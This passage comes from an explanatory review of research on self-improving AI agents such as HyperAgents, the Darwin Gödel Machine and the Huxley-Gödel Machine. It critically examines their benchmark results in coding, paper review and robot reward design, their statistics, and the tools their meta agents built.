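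For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution based on the clade's record, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. Draws are close to the pass rate for a clade with many tests but vary widely for a clade with few, so agents with little evidence can still be chosen. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the system increasingly chooses agents from the clades with the best records.

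Wang and colleagues also separate making agents from testing them. The DGM runs a full batch of tests on each new child straight away, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time and can stop testing a poor agent early. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

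Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for looking at clades by proving that a system with access to the true clade metaproductivity could act as a Gödel machine in this setting. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each modification uses one unit of it. The actual system only estimates clade metaproductivity, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its results.

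The estimate tracks later success better than the agents' own scores. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, its correlation with the best result among an agent's descendants was 0.778, compared with 0.285 for the DGM's measure. Both correlations are weighted toward estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, they were much closer, at 0.512 and 0.406. On Polyglot, the new measure had a clearly higher correlation with or without the weighting.

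After 800 tests on the same 60 tasks, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7%, two tasks more than the DGM's best agent, which solved 53.3%. The agent both methods started from solved 40%. The difference in computing time was larger, at 517 CPU-hours for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 1,231 for the DGM, though part of it comes from running modifications and tests in parallel without waiting for each other. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours, and the DGM reached 27.1% in 2,385.

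In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried this agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. With GPT-5 it solved 57.3%, slightly more than the 56.7% of the best officially checked entry at the time. They call this human-level agent design, but that entry used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. When both used GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved 49.0% and the human-designed SWE-agent solved 47.6%. On tasks absent from the earlier run, the gap was half a percentage point.

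Judging hyperagents by their descendants' results could be especially useful outside coding, where task scores are a poor measure of editing skill. Zhang and colleagues used descendants' results to select hyperagents for their transfer tests, but not to choose parents during a run.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared parents directly by generating children from each one by the same process. It used four pools, each containing the best agents from four systems, including HyperAgents. In all four pools, the parent with the highest test score was not the one whose children improved most on average. This evidence is limited, because the same outcome would occur about a third of the time if scores and later improvement were unrelated. High scorers also have less room to improve, and a small gain on a high score can still produce the best agent. Still, the result counts against using the score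 as the only guide.

### Sharing experience between lineages

In the DGM, an agent receives information only about its own work. If one branch develops a useful search tool and another a better way of checking repairs, no agent will have both unless one branch reinvents the other's improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that picks two parents at a time and lets each learn from the other.

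The choice of parents depends on performance and novelty. The system records which test tasks each agent solves and compares these records. Two agents that solve exactly the same tasks are at distance 0, and two that have no solved task in common are at distance 1. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it. The system then ranks the archive by

$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i \sqrt{\text{novelty}(i)}$$

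where $\alpha_i$ is performance, and takes the top two. An agent with performance 0.50 and novelty 0.36 gets 0.30, which beats an agent with performance 0.60 and novelty 0.16, at 0.24. Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias, but it can be decisive, since an agent with four exact equals in the archive gets zero however well it performs.

Each parent contributes its past code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the result. Both parents receive the combined material, and each uses it to plan and make changes to its own code. This produces two children, which join the archive if they can still do basic coding.

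Weng and colleagues compared this with a DGM-style system that generated the same number of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent solved 71.0% with groups and 56.7% without. On Polyglot the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. The systems also chose parents by different rules, so sharing may not account for all of the gain. Each SWE-bench run cost about $13,000, mostly for testing.

The history of the tools supports the explanation that sharing helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that appeared during the runs. The group system's best agent had eight of them, and the DGM-style system's best agent had five. The other four also appeared in the DGM-style system, but on branches that did not lead to its best agent. The group system's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents and the DGM-style system's best agent drew on 9, though a method that combines two parents tends to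 produce more ancestors anyway.

In another test, the researchers put bugs into agents' code and counted the iterations needed to repair them. The group system needed 1.4 iterations on average, and the DGM-style system needed 5. The group system had an advantage because it paired each broken agent with a working one whose experience it could use.

Hyperagents fall between the DGM and Group-Evolving Agents. Each child has one parent, as in the DGM, but the parent's meta agent can also read the results of other branches, though its initial prompt doesn't tell it to. Group-Evolving Agents supply the other parent's experience every time, but through a procedure that people wrote and the agents can't change.

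## Results on coding, paper review and robot reward design

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents in two main experiments. One covered coding alone and ran for 80 iterations, as the DGM had. The other covered paper review and robot reward design in the same runs and ran for 100 iterations. They kept the fourth area, mathematics grading, for later tests of whether skill at improvement carries over to new tasks.

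| | Coding | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Software project and an instruction | Full text of a research paper | Description of what the robot should do |
| Output | Changes to the code | "Accept" or "reject" | Reward function in Python |
| Score | Share of tasks that pass all tests | Share of decisions that match the conference's | Performance of the trained robot |
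| Training set | 60 tasks | 100 papers | 6 attempts at one task |
| Validation set | None | 100 papers | None |
| Test set | 165 tasks | 100 papers | 6 attempts at another task |
| Model that edits the program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Model that does the task | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |

Meta agents can read the results on the training tasks but cannot access the test tasks. At the end of a run, the researchers take the agent with the best validation score, or the best training score if there is no validation set, and evaluate it on the test tasks.

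The researchers ran each method five times and report the median, the middle of the five test scores, with a 95% confidence interval computed by bootstrapping. A program draws five scores at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and records their median. It does this 1,000 times, and the interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of these medians.

With only five runs, the worst run is the median in about 6% of the draws, and so is the best. The cut therefore removes neither, and the interval stretches from the worst run to the best. An interval of 0.590–0.750 means that the worst run scored 0.590 and the best 0.750.

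The researchers estimate that a joint run on paper review and robot reward design used about 83.6 million tokens. Editing took 33 million, and reading papers took nearly all the rest. The estimate is rough. It assumes that every child agent takes the full test, which many do not, but it counts only one set of 100 papers per iteration and omits the validation papers, on which the system also scores agents. It also excludes the computing used to train the simulated robots.

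### Coding

The DGM already had results on the Polyglot coding benchmark for hyperagents to try to match. Polyglot's public leaderboard lets an agent see the test results once and try again. In these experiments, as in the DGM's, the agent had one attempt and could not see the results. Zhang and colleagues also kept the DGM's models, including a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are low by current standards.

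| | Training tasks, start | Training tasks, end | Test, start | Test, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.140 | 0.340 (0.300–0.380) | 0.084 | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) |
| DGM | 0.140 | 0.380 | 0.142 | 0.307 |

Hyperagents gained slightly more on the test than the DGM (0.183 compared with 0.165), but they started lower, and even their best run ended below the DGM. The DGM's figures come from the earlier paper and are given here without an uncertainty interval. A score of 0.267 on 165 tasks is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction, which is more than the gap between the two systems. The paper describes the test as 165 unseen tasks in one place and as the full benchmark, most of it unseen, in another.

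The researchers call the improvements by hyperagents and the DGM comparable, which seems fair. This result is a modest success for hyperagents, because they started without the DGM's hand-written prompt for improving coding agents.

### Paper review

In paper review, the median test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 (0.590–0.750). DGM-custom, a version of the DGM whose instructions people rewrote for the task, reached 0.590 (0.570–0.650). A human-written reviewer scored 0.630. It comes from AI Scientist-v2, which writes research papers and uses the reviewer to improve them. The reviewer's prompt contains the NeurIPS conference's review form, along with instructions to rate qualities such as originality and clarity and to reject a paper when unsure.

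The Decoder accurately reports that performance "shoots from 0.0 to 0.710", but the increase overstates how much the agents learned about papers. The initial agent scores zero because the scoring code can't parse its answers. According to Mintlify's *paper review*, a documentation page for the released code, the sets contain equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so an agent that guesses at random scores about 0.5. This is consistent with the logs, in which one version accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time.

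An agent can therefore gain the first 0.5 just by answering "accept" or "reject" in the right format. Only the rise from 0.5 to 0.71 could reflect better judgement, and some of that may not be improvement, because GPT-4o might already score above 0.5 with a plain prompt and a working format. Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for that combination, which would have been a much more informative starting point than zero.

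The lead over the human-written reviewer is also less certain than it looks. With 100 papers, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

so its accuracy on papers of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.80. The interval across the five runs doesn't include this uncertainty, because the agents from all five took the same test.

Both reviewers judged the same papers, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. The eight-paper lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two reviewers disagreed on 12 or fewer of the 100 papers. The worst hyperagent run scored 0.590, below the human-written reviewer.

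Zhang and colleagues say that the score measures agreement with past decisions and that they did not evaluate the quality of reviews. Peer review is subjective, and another set of reviewers might have decided differently on many of these papers. An agent could score well by learning which features tend to go with acceptance, even if it misses the reasons a paper is good or bad. An accuracy of 0.71 also would not carry over directly to a real conference, which rejects most of its submissions.

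Some of the decisions may also have been in the model's training data. The papers come from NeurIPS 2023 and 2024 and ICLR 2024 and 2025, which publish their decisions, and a model trained on these could reproduce an outcome without judging the paper. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for this. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, before two of the four conferences had made their decisions, so memorization probably explains at most part of the score. It would also help every method that used GPT-4o, though a prompt could make recall more or less likely. Memorization is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that the agent can review papers than for the comparison between methods.

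### A robot that jumps

A reward function is a formula that gives a robot points at every moment, depending on what it is doing. A learning algorithm tries out many behaviours and shifts the robot toward those that earn more points. The hyperagent has to write the formula and is scored on how the robot behaves after training, so a formula that looks sensible but produces the wrong behaviour scores badly.

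The robot is a simulated Go2, a four-legged machine about the size of a dog. In the configuration Mintlify documents, 4,096 copies of the robot train in parallel for 101 rounds, and the simulator scores the result over 20 seconds. The training task is to walk forward at a set speed, and the test task is to raise the torso as high as possible, so the agent has to write a reward formula for a goal it never worked on during the run.

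The obvious formula for the test gives points equal to the height of the torso:

$$r_t = z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the height at time $t$. This is the default that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison. It rewards exactly what the test measures, yet a robot trained on it always ends up standing still, as tall as it can.

A robot has to crouch before it can jump. Crouching immediately loses points, and a clumsy first jump regains few of them. Once the robot is standing tall, almost any small change in behaviour lowers its total, so training leaves it there. This is a local optimum, which is better than the nearby options but not the best overall. To get the robot to jump, a formula has to reward intermediate steps, such as lowering the torso first.

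The hyperagents almost always wrote formulas that made the robot jump. Their median test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 (0.355–0.436), compared with 0.348 for the default. DGM-custom often got stuck on formulas that made the robot stand tall, and its median was also 0.348 (0.305–0.385).

A standing robot scores 0.348. Most of the improvement from 0.060 came from reaching that level, which mainly requires code that runs. The initial agent often wrote formulas that referred to variables the simulator doesn't have, and later versions avoided this with a list of valid ones. In the published code, the input for the walking task includes a default formula. If the height test also included one, an agent could have scored 0.348 by returning it unchanged.

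The median score for jumping is only 0.024 higher than the score for standing. The result is still a real achievement, since all five hyperagent runs scored above the default and the agents had practised only on walking. But the evidence comes from one robot and two tasks. *Self-Improving Hyperagents*, a post on the personal blog thinkingaides, also questions whether jumping is the right answer, since a robot standing on its hind legs might raise its torso higher and keep it there. The test can show only that the agents avoided one known trap, not how good they are at designing rewards in general.

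The best paper reviewer and the best reward designer are also different programs, and Zhang and colleagues published the edits behind each. One run can produce a specialist in each area, which is useful but a weaker result than one program that does both jobs equally well.

### What the comparison runs isolate

The table gives the median test score for each method, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

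| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent that never changes | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-custom | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

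The full system did much better than the runs with a fixed meta agent, and the difference shows what the changes to the meta agent contribute. In all five runs with a fixed meta agent, the resulting paper reviewer scored far below chance.

This failure is strange because Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which made the edits, can easily add a line asking for "accept" or "reject". The likely cause is the one-sentence prompt, which leaves out the task and the results. A model could tidy the code and add error handling a hundred times without any information about what a correct answer looks like. In the full system, later meta agents put past results into their own prompts, and that alone might solve the problem.

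The experiment therefore compares a meta agent that can change with a very poor one that can't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains come partly from improvements in the meta agent, and the results support this. But a person could have made the most important of these improvements in a few minutes by adding the task and the results to the prompt. A harder test would start with a good meta agent and compare runs in which it can change with runs in which it can't.

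DGM-custom comes closest to that test. Its prompt can't change, but it includes the task and the results. With this prompt, the DGM's median rose from zero in both areas to 0.590 and 0.348. Most of the advantage of hyperagents therefore disappeared once people had written decent instructions for the DGM, although hyperagents didn't need anyone to write those instructions.

The runs without an archive test how much it helps to keep earlier versions. These runs always continue from the newest version, so a single edit that breaks the answer format can undo all earlier progress. At least one run reached 0.560 in paper review, but at least three ended at zero.

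### Why so many scores are zero

A child must pass a small test in both areas before taking the full test in either, which makes the weaker methods look worse. Suppose an edit repairs the answer format in paper review, so that the child would judge 60 of 100 training papers correctly, but its reward functions still work only one time in five. About half the time, all three of its attempts in the small robot test will fail. The system then skips the other 90 training papers and counts them as wrong, so the child scores about 6 out of 100.

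The system can hardly distinguish a version that fixes only one of the two problems from one that fixes neither, so it may not build on the partial fix. A method that rarely fixes either problem therefore needs luck to fix both in the same line of descent. The same rule applies to every method, but it most harms those that start with the least information about the task.

Medians add to the effect, because three zeros in five runs make the median zero however well the other two did. In several baselines, some runs end at zero and others near 0.5, depending on whether the best agent gives readable answers. The original DGM's median of 0.0 in paper review and its best run of 0.510 both reflect answer format, not any ability to judge papers.

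### Whether the differences are statistically significant

Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents beat the original DGM and both reduced versions of the system in both areas, with p-values below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the methods were equally good. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs each run of one method with a run of the other and ranks the differences by size.

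With five pairs, this test has a limit. If two methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other, so there are $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns of winners. The most extreme result is a win in all five pairs. A two-sided test counts a clean sweep by either method, which gives

$$p = \frac{2}{32} = 0.0625$$

This is the smallest value it can produce, so no result could have been as low as 0.05. The documentation of the analysis code on Mintlify explains the reported figures. The tests are one-sided, so they count only a sweep by the method the researchers expect to win, and the smallest possible value is $1/32$, or 0.031.

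One-sided tests on five pairs are weak evidence by themselves, and it isn't clear what connects the two runs in a pair. The scores are more convincing because the intervals show the worst and best runs, and the worst hyperagent run beat the best run of each of these three baselines in both areas. In robot reward design the margin was sometimes small (0.355 against 0.348).

The pairing therefore doesn't matter. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, and only one puts the five highest in the hyperagents' group. The probability of this happening by chance is about 0.004, or 0.008 for a two-sided test. The result would remain significant even after a strict correction for six comparisons. These differences are almost certainly real, even if the baselines are open to criticism.

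The hyperagents' scores overlap with DGM-custom's in both paper review and robot reward design, and Zhang and colleagues report that neither difference is significant. In paper review, the hyperagents' median of 0.710 is above DGM-custom's best run of 0.650, so at least three of the five hyperagent runs beat every DGM-custom run. This hints at a real advantage, though all of these scores come from the same 100 papers. The evidence is weaker in robot reward design, where DGM-custom's best run beat the hyperagents' median. More runs and a larger set of papers could settle the question fairly easily, at least in paper review.

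### The choice of models and the amount of computing

thinkingaides praises much of the study's design but objects to its choice of models, which appears only in an appendix and, according to the blog, without a justification. The main complaint is that Claude 4.5 Sonnet both wrote the robot's reward functions and judged them.

The paper lists Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the model for "evaluation", meaning that the task agent calls it while the system is evaluating that agent. The simulator produces the score by measuring what the robot does, so no model grades its own work. The appendix briefly gives the reasons for the choice of models, which were cost, limits on request rates, response time and ability at the task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the reward functions because they are code.

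A better objection is that in paper review, a newer and stronger model wrote the instructions for an older one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet presumably learned a good deal in training about how reviewers judge papers, and its edits could pass this on to GPT-4o. A single well-written prompt might then produce some of the gain without an archive or a changing meta agent. The researchers could have checked this by showing Claude 4.5 Sonnet a few results, asking it to write a reviewing prompt once, and testing GPT-4o with that prompt. They could also have had Claude 4.5 Sonnet judge the papers itself. Every method used the same models within a task area, so this objection affects the size of the gains more than the ranking of the self-improving systems.

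Computing could also affect the ranking, since some methods may use more of it than others over 100 iterations. A meta agent that reads through past results before each edit uses more tokens than one that starts editing at once. The time limits leave room for large differences. Mintlify gives a limit of five hours for testing in each iteration, in addition to the six hours for editing. Zhang and colleagues estimate computing use only for their own system.

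Extra computing at run time probably doesn't explain the best paper reviewer's score. In the published edits, it still calls GPT-4o once per paper, but with much longer instructions. The best reward designer can try again after a failed call, which uses slightly more computing. It is unclear how much computing went into finding these agents. If the hyperagents used twice as many tokens per iteration as DGM-custom, a fair comparison would have given DGM-custom twice as many iterations, and its small deficit might have shrunk or disappeared.

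## The tools the system built for its own improvement

Some of the edits in the logs change how a hyperagent reviews papers or writes reward functions. Others change the meta agent, and therefore how later versions make their own edits. Zhang and colleagues published examples of both.

### Edits to the task agent

In paper review, the meta agent first tried telling the reviewer to be "rigorous and critical" and to reject papers by default, in generation 39 (versions are numbered by generation). This worked unreliably, and by generation 54 the agent had concluded that it should "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It then introduced a two-stage checklist. The reviewer first looks for weaknesses under five headings, such as novelty, methods and experiments, and then rejects any paper with one critical flaw or at least two significant weaknesses.

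Zhang and colleagues credit this move from attitude to structure with better and more stable reviewing. The published edits behind the best reviewer only partly support this. They add the strict persona and then the two stages, but the last edit replaces the stages with a list of seven conditions that a paper must meet and eight grounds for rejection. It also removes the fields where GPT-4o had to list weaknesses and explain its decision, so the model must now answer with a single word and writes no analysis first. The final prompt also keeps some attitude instructions, such as to "err on the side of rejection". The lesson the agent recorded may therefore not be the reason its reviewer improved.

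The robot edits are easier to interpret. The list of valid simulator variables, added in generation 8, has 11 entries, including the robot's position, speed and joint angles. Generations 12 and 13 tightened the rules and added code examples and typical sizes for rewards and penalties. One new rule banned code that checks for and then uses a joint-torque variable, which the simulator doesn't have. The list removes the cause of crashes over missing variables, so there is little doubt about why that edit helped.

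In mathematics grading, the first agents tended to solve the problem instead of grading the solution. Generation 3 corrected this by defining the possible grades. Generation 168 added a checklist for each solution and a decision tree that turns the checklist answers into a grade.

### Edits to the meta agent

The starting meta agent's prompt contains no results. Later versions added code to collect information and put it in front of the model.

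| Tool | What it reads | What it stores | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of past evaluations | Up to ten result files | Nothing | A success rate, in the meta agent's prompt |
| Performance tracker | The score of each version | Version number, task area, score and time | Best, worst and average scores, and the recent trend |
| Persistent memory | Notes that the meta agent writes | Each note with a name and a time | The notes, to later meta agents |
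| Planning by iterations left | The number of iterations left | Nothing | Advice on how ambitious the next edit should be |
| Detection of one-sided predictions | How often the task agent gives each answer | The shares for each version | A warning when one answer dominates |

The agents also wrote reusable prompt templates, which save work but carry no information from one version to the next.

The tracker calculates the trend by comparing the last five scores with the five before them:

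$$\text{trend} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=n-4}^{n} \alpha_i \; - \; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=n-9}^{n-5} \alpha_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the $i$-th recorded score and $n$ is the number of scores so far. If the last five scores average 0.58 and the previous five average 0.52, the trend is +0.06. This measure would suit a single line of versions, but the archive branches, so five good scores in a row may mean only that the loop happened to draw its parents from a good branch.

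The planning tool is a crude rule based on how many iterations are left. It recommends fundamental changes when more than five remain, refining what exists when three to five remain, and only safe fixes after that. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the way people budget their resources, and report that early versions made more ambitious changes than later ones. But in a run of 100 iterations, the advice stays the same for about the first 95, so this code can't have caused a gradual shift toward less ambitious changes.

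The analysis tool has a similar weakness. According to its code comment, it uses recent evaluations, but the published excerpt takes the last ten files from a list that Python doesn't sort by date. The meta agent may therefore receive a success rate based on old versions. Even a rough success rate still gives it more information than the starting prompt did.

In at least one edit, the system put detailed evaluation results into a prompt. The prompt for a late version of a mathematics grader lists the grader's own mistakes "based on actual evaluation data". In 11 cases it had given no credit to a solution that deserved partial credit, and in 7 cases it had given partial credit to a solution that deserved none. The new prompt has a separate instruction for each type of mistake.

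### Generations 55 to 66

The fullest example of the memory in use comes from a run on paper review and robot reward design. The meta agent's notes cover three versions of the paper reviewer:

| Generation | Share of papers it accepted | Correct on papers the conference accepted | Correct on papers the conference rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25% | 38% | 88% | 63% |
| 64 | 53% | 64% | 58% | 61% |
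| 66 | 94% | 96% | 8% | 52% |

Generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected most of the good papers. Generation 64 recognised good and bad papers about equally well. Early on 7 January 2026, a meta agent stored a comparison of the two and concluded that the next step was to combine the critical reasoning of 55 with the balance of 64.

Twenty minutes later, the next result in the published notes was much worse. A meta agent recorded that generation 66 had accepted 94% of the papers, and it blamed the changes made in generation 65. In a longer analysis, it traced the problem to prompt phrases such as "critical yet fair" and "recognize strong work", which it thought had made the reviewer too lenient.

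Three minutes after recording the failure, the system stored a description of its correction. The new prompt gave the reviewer specific grounds for rejection and an instruction to reject borderline papers unless their contribution was clearly valuable. The aim was to reject about 60% of papers. The stored plan also set a target of 62–64% accuracy for the next version, with 55–65% of papers rejected.

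The earlier notes probably shaped that target. A meta agent looking only at generation 66 could tell that the reviewer needed to be stricter, but not by how much. The new target of about 60% is roughly halfway between the 75% of papers that generation 55 rejected and the 47% that generation 64 rejected. Without a record of generation 55, the agent could easily have made the reviewer too harsh again.

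The notes are less reliable as analysis. Generation 55 beat generation 64 by only two papers out of 100, which could easily be chance, though the difference in how many papers they accepted is far too large to be. Another summary by the meta agent gives generation 64's rejection rate as 53%, but that was its acceptance rate. The conferences had accepted half the papers, and the reviewer accepted 64% of those and 42% of the rest, or 53% overall. The mistake is harmless here, but an error in a stored note can mislead every later version that reads it.

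The episode is good evidence that stored notes influenced an edit, but it doesn't show that the edit worked, because Zhang and colleagues don't give the score of the version that followed this correction.

The paper does give before-and-after figures for a separate case, the reviewer that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. On a set split evenly between accepted and rejected papers, that means it rejected one paper in 100, and the conference had accepted that one. The detection code added a warning about the imbalance to the meta agent's prompt. After the correction, the reviewer's answers were more balanced and its accuracy was 63%.

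Balance alone would have brought accuracy only to about 50%. The other 13 points must come from some ability to tell good papers from bad ones. GPT-4o probably already had that ability, but the earlier prompt kept the model from using it. The warning was useful, but the problem was easy to spot, and anyone who looked at 99 acceptances in a row would have made much the same correction.

### What these examples can prove

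Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody asked for any of these tools, and suggest that capable systems may develop such tools spontaneously once they can change their own code. But the tools weren't entirely unprompted, since two of the five in the table use inputs that the starting program already supplied: the past results and the number of iterations left.

As with the parent-selection rules the agents wrote, the model had surely seen many logging classes, memory files and prompt templates in training, so writing them is weak evidence that the agents discovered something new. It is harder to notice which tool would help and then use it well. The episode with generation 66 is some evidence that the system could do this, but a tracker's code would look just as impressive if no agent ever called it.

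The researchers also chose the examples, and they don't report how often each tool appeared or how often agents used it. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), an outside test, includes a run in which HyperAgents could modify the whole repository. Of the 80 changes it retained, 53.8% concerned the harness, or scaffold, and none concerned the meta level. Another system, HyperDSH, had explicit permission to change its own improver, and 20.5–45.2% of its retained changes did so. Yet the best HyperDSH version scored 1.326 on new tasks, below the HyperAgents version's 1.433. The two systems improved different starting programs, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the HyperAgents run shows that a hyperagent can do well without keeping any meta-level tools, and that permission to build them doesn't guarantee they will appear.

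The tools may still have helped in the original runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the meta agent as a whole by moving it to a new task, but they didn't remove the memory or the tracker separately to see what each contributed.

### Whether the stored explanations matter

An agent's performance can rise after a note is added to its prompt, even if the note's content has nothing to do with the improvement. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four systems that learn from experience. They removed the content the agents had stored, scrambled it, or replaced it with material from unrelated tasks, and they distinguished raw records of past attempts from condensed lessons.

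Performance usually dropped a lot when the researchers tampered with the raw records, but changed little when they tampered with the lessons. One system that stored only lessons did worse when they removed the lessons. But it did about as well with corrupted or irrelevant lessons, or even meaningless symbols, as with the real ones, so having some text there seemed to help regardless of its content.

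The hyperagents' memory holds both kinds of information. "Generation 66 accepted 94% of papers" is close to a raw record, and "explicit criteria work better than subjective guidance" is a condensed lesson. If the pattern Zhao and colleagues found also holds here, the figures matter more than the lessons. However, they studied agents solving tasks, and an agent rewriting a prompt may use its notes differently. One could test this by giving a hyperagent the notes from another run and checking whether its edits change.

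Even wrong feedback can lead to useful edits. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve a prompt after showing it the prompt's answers alongside an answer key. In some runs the key was deliberately wrong. They found no significant loss of accuracy from the wrong keys on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic, although their tests could have missed a moderate one. They think the gains come mostly from general instructions, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown", and rarely from insight into a particular question. Much of what the paper-review edits added is similarly general advice that a model could have written without seeing any results.

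More records are not always better. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared three ways of informing a fixed meta agent that designs new agents. The best agent's test score, averaged over four benchmarks, was 52.2% when the meta agent received every earlier design, 55.9% when it received only the seven it had started with, and 55.2% when it received the seven best so far. These are averages of only three runs, but they suggest that a growing archive can hinder the meta agent as well as help it. A hyperagent has an advantage because it can search its records and decide what to keep.

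There is also some evidence that what a meta agent reads changes what it tries. *MetaShare* (2026) describes a run in which an audit of past failures produced a list of directions to explore. The three meta agents then stopped asking the model several times and combining the answers. Two of them proposed choosing between different models, and the third proposed breaking problems into parts. DGM-H could also have changed models but didn't in any run. The detailed account covers only one run, so it doesn't show how often this works.

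*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) extends the HyperAgents code in a way that could make stored explanations more trustworthy. In the original system, a note that blames a phrase for a bad result can stay in memory whether or not it is true. The extension adds an editable module that predicts what a modification will do. After the evaluation, the meta agent revises the module using the predicted and actual outcomes, which can show that the module was wrong.

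### Whether edits fix the failures that prompted them

Most DGM edits start from a model's diagnosis of one task that the parent agent failed. If the diagnosis guides the edit, the new version should solve that task more often than the other tasks the parent failed. Rong He tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the DGM's public logs. The comparison is fair because the DGM had picked the failed task at random for the edits in this analysis.

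The measure for a single edit is

$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\text{other failures})$$

where $Y(e)$ is 1 if the child solves the task $e$ that prompted the edit and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the other failures that the child solves. Suppose a parent failed 21 tasks. If the child solves the chosen one and 2 of the other 20, $d$ is 0.9. If it solves the same 2 but not the chosen one, $d$ is −0.1. When the choice of task makes no difference, these values average out to zero.

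The logs contained 145 suitable edits. The children solved the task that had prompted the edit in 8.3% of cases and the parent's other failed tasks in 11.6%. The difference is −3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0, so there is no sign that edits fixed the failures that prompted them more often than they fixed other failures. An advantage of eight points would probably have shown up.

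This is less surprising because the DGM is prompted for general improvements, and the agent that writes the code isn't given the failed task. In one run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines. Such a tool could help with many tasks, in which case $d$ would be near zero even though the edit was useful.

A second result gives a stronger reason not to infer good diagnosis from rising scores. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Rong He simulated runs that used the DGM's rules for choosing parents, with edits that varied as much as the real ones but had no effect on average. The best score in these simulations was typically 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. Selection among edits that didn't help on average would therefore have been enough to produce the DGM's gains,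 though the simulations don't prove that this is what happened.

Rong He also ran controlled experiments in which small models revised their own instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. The feedback did direct these edits. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, fixed the question it had seen 51.9% of the time and its other failures 27.4% of the time. But its overall score fell by 19 points on average, largely because it often rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of its answers. When the researcher planted faulty rules in the instructions, so that many failures had the same cause, the edits raised the score by 5.4 points.

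In a second experiment, Rong He kept the failed question the same and changed what the model saw. Qwen3-4B fixed the question 20 points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a different one from the same category. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not significant. Fixing the question did not reliably improve accuracy on new questions. That accuracy improved mainly where many failures shared a cause that an edit could remove.

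The models' written diagnoses were sometimes wrong. One planted rule told Qwen3-4B to write numbers as words, so it answered "five" where the scoring expected "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, it wrongly diagnosed that it had broken the rule. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two made the rule stricter. A hyperagent that stored such a diagnosis would pass the mistake on to its descendants.

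These results apply only partly to hyperagents. The logs come from the DGM, whose fixed prompt shows one failure at a time, while a hyperagent's meta agent can look at a hundred results at once. The controlled experiments used models far weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The hyperagents' clearest successes also involved failures with shared causes, where *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* found gains. Generation 66 misjudged 48 of 100 papers, 46 of which it should have rejected. A stricter prompt could fix many of these mistakes together, so comparing one with the others would reveal very little.

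The finding about selection applies more directly to hyperagents because they go through much the same selection. A sensible note followed by a better score could therefore be a coincidence. To test this, researchers could give some meta agents the real results and others the results from an unrelated version, then compare all the children before any selection.

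## Testing whether it became better at improving

A task score can keep rising even if the program that makes the edits stays the same. Suppose a meta agent never changes, one in five of its edits adds two points, and the system discards the rest. After 100 edits, the task agent's score has risen by about 40 points, but the hundredth edit was no more likely to help than the first.

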